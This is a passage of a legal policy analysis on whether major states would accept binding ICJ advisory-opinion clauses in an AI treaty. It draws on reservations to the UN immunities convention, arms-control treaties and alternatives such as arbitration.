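The United Nations' official treaty record, *Convention sur les privilèges et immunités des Nations Unies*, lists 162 parties to the General Convention. The table groups the thirteen reservations to Section 30 by what they reject, using the English texts in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations*.

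| What the state rejects | States and year of joining |
|---|---|
| Going to the Court without its consent in each case, and the duty to accept an opinion as decisive | Albania (1957), Algeria (1963), Belarus (1953), Qatar (2007), Romania (1956), Russia (1953, as the Soviet Union), Saudi Arabia (2015), South Africa (2002), Ukraine (1953), Viet Nam (1988) |
| Only going to the Court without its consent in each case | Indonesia (1972), Nepal (1965) |
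| Section 30 in general, without details | China (1979) |
| Only the duty to accept an opinion as decisive | None |

No state clearly refused lawsuits while accepting binding opinions. Indonesia came closest, because it reserved the right to insist on consent before a dispute goes to the Court "for a ruling", which might mean only a judgment. The Soviet Union avoided that ambiguity by stating that its reservation also applied to the promise to accept an opinion. Saudi Arabia first wrote only that Section 30 did not bind it, then added in 2016 that it did not consider opinions decisive in differences between the UN and a member state. These governments evidently understood that the advisory procedure could bind them too.

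The wording could matter in a dispute. If Nepal agreed to let a difference with the UN go to the Court, it would have to accept the opinion as decisive, because it never excluded the obligation to do so. Russia could agree to the same procedure and still treat the opinion as advice.

The other 149 parties accepted Section 30 in full. Only about seventy-five states accept the Court's general jurisdiction over legal disputes, so at least seventy or so of these parties accepted Section 30 without accepting that jurisdiction. This is good evidence that states that generally avoid the Court will accept it for one narrow subject. But Section 30 also allows lawsuits between states, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the advisory procedure persuaded them.

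### Do old reservations reflect current policy?

Four states withdrew their reservations as communist rule collapsed across the Soviet bloc: Bulgaria (August 1989), Hungary (December 1989), Mongolia (1990) and Czechoslovakia (1991). Hungary also withdrew its reservations to the matching clauses of the Specialized Agencies Convention on the same day (United Nations, 1989). East Germany's reservation ended when the country ceased to exist.

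Reservations have also become less common among new parties. The Convention had 124 parties when the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on Romania and Dumitru Mazilu, *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989). Forty-one of today's parties joined after that. Of those 41, only South Africa, Qatar and Saudi Arabia excluded Section 30. Eleven are former Soviet republics, and none of them copied the Soviet reservation.

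Some states may keep their remaining reservations more from inertia than from policy. Romania accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 2015, with exceptions, but has not withdrawn its 1956 reservation. Ukraine has sued Russia at the Court twice. South Africa described its reservation as temporary, "pending a decision" on the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and still had it when it sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in 2023. These governments might well accept a new clause if asked today.

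Ago's *"Binding" Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice* lists Cuba and Poland among the reserving states, but the UN's record shows no reservation to the General Convention by either.

### The United Kingdom's objections

Between 1954 and 1990 the United Kingdom objected to reservations to Section 30 by fifteen states, including the Soviet Union and Viet Nam. It argued each time that a state joining the Convention had no right to make such a reservation. The UN's record lists no British objection to the three reservations made since then. Lebanon appears to be the only other state that objected, and only to the Soviet reservation.

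The British position has some logic, because a state that accepts the UN's immunities but rejects Section 30 can act on its own reading of the Convention without accepting the Court's. However, the Convention does not prohibit reservations, and one party's objection cannot bind another to a clause it has rejected. The United Kingdom had objected to Romania's reservation in 1956, yet the judges said in 1989 that they would "of course" have to consider the reservation if the UN invoked Section 30. Drafters who want the clause to bind every party therefore need to prohibit reservations in the treaty.

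### Would the main AI powers consent?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, so a treaty would achieve little without the United States and China. Russia and India matter less for AI but have large armed forces and long experience negotiating arms control.

**China** reserved its position on Section 30 as a whole and has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction since the People's Republic took China's seat at the UN in 1971. It takes part in advisory proceedings, however. In the 2018 proceedings on the Chagos Archipelago, which Mauritius claims from the United Kingdom, China stressed that the Court should not use an advisory opinion to get around a state's right to refuse judicial settlement of a bilateral dispute. A clause that China had accepted would meet that objection.

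China has nevertheless accepted binding rulings elsewhere. It joined the WTO in 2001, although membership includes compulsory dispute settlement and allows no reservations to the organisation's founding agreement. It evidently considered access to foreign markets worth accepting those terms. An AI treaty would need to offer a comparable benefit, such as access to advanced chips or reliable inspections of American data centres.

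**The United States** attached reservations to the General Convention about taxes, national service and the removal of people who abuse their right of residence, but none about Section 30. When it joined the Convention in 1970, it still accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, but it ended that acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for armed rebels. When it joined the Genocide Convention in 1988, it insisted on giving specific consent to each case at the Court. Its acceptance of Section 30 is therefore weak evidence of what it would sign now.

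American governments may also dislike advisory proceedings on subjects that concern them only indirectly. The United States is not a party to the labour convention in the right-to-strike case, but it asked to take part and filed two sets of written arguments. The International Court of Justice recorded that it withdrew both in September 2025, a month before the hearings. The United Kingdom had withdrawn its statement the year before. A state can leave ordinary advisory proceedings with few legal consequences, but under a binding-opinion clause it would have to accept the result even if it stayed away.

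**Russia** has kept the Soviet reservation to Section 30. The Soviet Union did accept the Court's jurisdiction under six human rights treaties in 1989, but Georgia and Ukraine later used the one on racial discrimination to sue Russia, which is unlikely to have encouraged it to accept more clauses of this kind.

**India** joined the General Convention in 1948 without a reservation. It accepts the Court's general jurisdiction but excludes several kinds of dispute, including those with other Commonwealth states and those connected with hostilities or self-defence. Under the Genocide Convention, it requires the consent of all parties to each case. It might accept a clause about technical definitions but would probably want an exception for military AI.

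The General Convention also binds its parties for longer than an AI treaty is likely to. Under Section 35, a state is bound as long as it belongs to the UN, unless a revised convention replaces this one. Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. This right to withdraw makes it easier for a state to accept a strict dispute clause, but the state can also escape the clause more easily by leaving the treaty.

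### What did states accept in arms control treaties?

The closest models for an AI treaty with inspections come from chemical and nuclear arms control. None of the three in the table makes an advisory opinion binding.

| Agreement | Lawsuit at the Court | Advisory opinion | Binding result without further consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XIV | Only if both states agree | Allowed, with authorisation from the UN General Assembly | No |
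| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article VI | Only if both states agree | Allowed, with authorisation from the UN General Assembly | No |
| Standard IAEA safeguards agreement | Not provided for | Not provided for | Yes, by arbitration, with an important exception |

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states in a dispute with each other, or with the convention's own organisation, the OPCW, to consult and choose a peaceful method of settlement. The OPCW's Executive Council may offer its help, recommend a time limit or call on the states to start a procedure of their choice. It can also seek an advisory opinion, but the convention does not require anyone to accept it. China, Russia, the United States and India have all joined on these terms.

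The 1996 test ban treaty copies this arrangement almost word for word. It has never entered into force, because forty-four named states must ratify it first and several, including the United States, China and India, have not.

The drafters of both treaties thus knew about advisory opinions and chose to leave them non-binding. They had recent models of binding clauses in the 1986 Vienna Convention and the 1988 drug trafficking convention. A negotiator who proposed such a clause for AI would be asking governments for something they left out of both treaties.

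The safeguards agreements are more encouraging. Each non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude one with the IAEA, whose inspectors then check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If the state and the IAEA cannot settle a dispute about the agreement, either can take it to an arbitral tribunal, whose decision binds both. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a side fails to name anyone within thirty days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint an arbitrator.

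The exception is for the most serious disputes. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, the state cannot take that finding or the Board's response to arbitration. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. Governments therefore accepted binding arbitration with the IAEA over what an agreement means, but left the most urgent security findings to a political body.

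An AI treaty could divide disputes in the same way. For example, the Court would decide what counts as a "covered cluster", while the agency's council would decide whether a training run was dangerous enough to require immediate action. But the five nuclear-armed states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept these inspections, so the agreements are weak evidence of what the United States, China or Russia would accept for themselves.

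### Why might a wary state agree?

A binding-opinion clause lets the agency bring the disagreement to the Court, whereas an ordinary compromissory clause would require another government to sue. A small state might hesitate to sue the United States, and the United States might find it humiliating to answer a lawsuit by China. The small state and the United States could both find it easier to argue with an agency about the meaning of a definition.

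The clause could also give all the parties a single interpretation of the treaty. In the right-to-strike case, a significant majority of the parties to the 1948 labour convention had accepted that it protected strikes, but others disagreed, so the judges could not treat this practice as an agreement among the parties. The opinion gave an answer that no majority of governments could have imposed. An AI agency would need such an answer for its inspectors to apply the same rules in California and Shenzhen. In practice, the agency would apply it to every member, not only the one in dispute.

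A state would also give up less than it would by accepting the Court's general jurisdiction. The clause covers only legal questions about one treaty, and drafters can limit it further to certain articles. The vote before each request should stop some frivolous or hostile cases.

### Why might it refuse?

A government's lawyers could reasonably call the procedure a disguised lawsuit. If the agency accuses a state of breaking the treaty and asks the Court whether it did, and the state has promised to obey the opinion, the state has most of a defendant's burdens but not all of a defendant's protections. For instance, it may not be able to choose a judge, and the agency may have drafted the question. Most of the states that reserved their position on Section 30 rejected both parts of it, which suggests that they saw the resemblance to a lawsuit.

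A second difficulty is that a majority could request an opinion over a state's objections. The ILO's Governing Body sent the strike question to the Court over the objections of the employers and several member states, as Leiden Law Blog reported. China or the United States would expect the same treatment from an AI agency whose council decided by simple majority. Giving them a veto over requests would remove that reason to stay out, but it would also let them block other members from using the clause against them. Requiring a two-thirds vote, or limiting the veto to a few months while talks continue, would be a compromise, though probably not enough for a government that distrusts the whole procedure.

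Weak enforcement is a third reason for doubt, mainly for states that want the clause to constrain others. Ten months after the Court's 2025 opinion on Israel and UNRWA, Israeli authorities entered the agency's training centre at Kalandia in East Jerusalem, stayed there and began unauthorised works. The UN's spokesperson called this inconsistent with the General Convention, according to Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026). That opinion was probably only advisory, so the episode does not show whether a state would keep a promise to obey. But even if the opinion had been decisive, the UN would have had no police to recover the building.

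A government might therefore reject the clause as too binding while its rival rejects it as not binding enough, and both could be right. A state that usually follows rulings has something to lose by agreeing, and it may doubt that its opponent will follow them too.

### Would another method be easier to accept?

The main alternatives differ in who can use them and in what they can decide.

| | Binding opinion | Compromissory clause | Arbitration | Expert panel |
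|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency be one side? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a body have to vote first? | Yes | No | No | Only if the treaty requires it |
| Can it keep evidence secret? | With difficulty | With difficulty | More easily | More easily |
| Will later cases get the same answer? | Probably | Probably | Less certain | Probably on technical standards |
| Best suited to | Meaning of the treaty | Disputes between states | A whole dispute with the agency | Technical facts |

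For two states willing to be sued, a compromissory clause is better than a binding-opinion clause. Either state can bring a case without first winning a vote, the Court can order binding interim measures, and the UN Charter obliges both states to comply with the judgment. But the agency cannot be a party, and the clause requires consent to be sued, which the United States, China, Russia and India often withhold.

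Arbitration is the stronger alternative in disputes with an agency. Each side chooses an arbitrator, which may reassure a government that distrusts the Court's fifteen judges, and the hearings can be private. Arbitration also does not depend on the General Assembly. But separate tribunals may read the same definition differently. A standing tribunal with the same members for every case would reduce that risk, but someone would have to appoint them, and a state might block appointments, as the United States did in the WTO, where the appeals body stopped working in 2019.

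Arbitration does not guarantee that a major power will cooperate either. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case about the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it rejected the tribunal's award in 2016. It had agreed to compulsory settlement when it joined the convention, but argued that this dispute fell outside its consent.

An expert panel is probably the easiest method for governments to accept, because it does not rule on anyone's legal duties. An AI treaty would need a panel for factual questions anyway, so the choice is whether the Court or arbitrators should decide legal questions. If the United States and China refused the Court but accepted arbitration, the drafters should choose arbitration.

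### Should the treaty ban reservations?

A ban on reservations would prevent AI powers from joining the treaty while excluding its dispute clause, as China and Russia did with Section 30. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, and the test ban treaty has a similar rule. But a ban is much harder for governments to accept when the dispute clause is binding. They had less reason to object to the clauses in those two treaties, which allow a dispute to go to the Court only if the states involved agree.

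A ban on reservations could also provoke resistance on principle. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it kept its constitutional right to attach reservations to treaties, despite the convention's ban on them. An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds majority if the United States joined it through Senate approval.

One compromise would follow the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which prohibits general reservations but lets states exclude a few subjects from compulsory settlement, including disputes about military activities. An AI treaty could similarly let states exclude classified military systems but require every party to accept the clause for commercial data centres. The drafters would have to define "military" narrowly, because a state could otherwise avoid the Court by putting soldiers in charge of a commercial site.

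If even that were too much for China or the United States, dropping the dispute clause would usually be better than losing either of them. A state that accepts inspections but not the Court still has to open its data centres, which a state outside the treaty doesn't have to do.

### Could the clause be optional?

An opt-in protocol would put the binding-opinion clause in a separate agreement that members could join when they liked. The 1961 and 1963 Vienna conventions on diplomats and consuls have optional protocols that send disputes to the Court. India used the consular protocol in 2017 to sue Pakistan over an Indian prisoner on death row.

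The United States has shown the weakness of this arrangement. It relied on both protocols against Iran after the seizure of its embassy in Tehran, but it left the consular protocol in 2005, after losing a case about Mexican prisoners on death row, and announced its withdrawal from the diplomatic one in 2018, after the State of Palestine sued it for moving its embassy to Jerusalem. China never joined either. An optional AI protocol would probably attract states that already trust the Court, but not the ones whose data centres matter most.

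Drafters could make the protocol more attractive by allowing only states that accept it to start the procedure. The United States could then use the clause against China only if China could use it against the United States. A weaker version, modelled on Nepal's reservation, could let each state refuse a particular request but bind it to the opinion once it had agreed to the request. This version would do little against a state determined to cheat, but it would give two governments that both wanted an answer a procedure in which the agency could take part.

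The protocol should also keep a state bound by the Court's opinion in any dispute that began before the state's withdrawal took effect. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw on ninety days' notice, much less time than the Court usually needs for an opinion. If an AI treaty copied that notice period, a state that expected to lose could withdraw before the Court gave its opinion.
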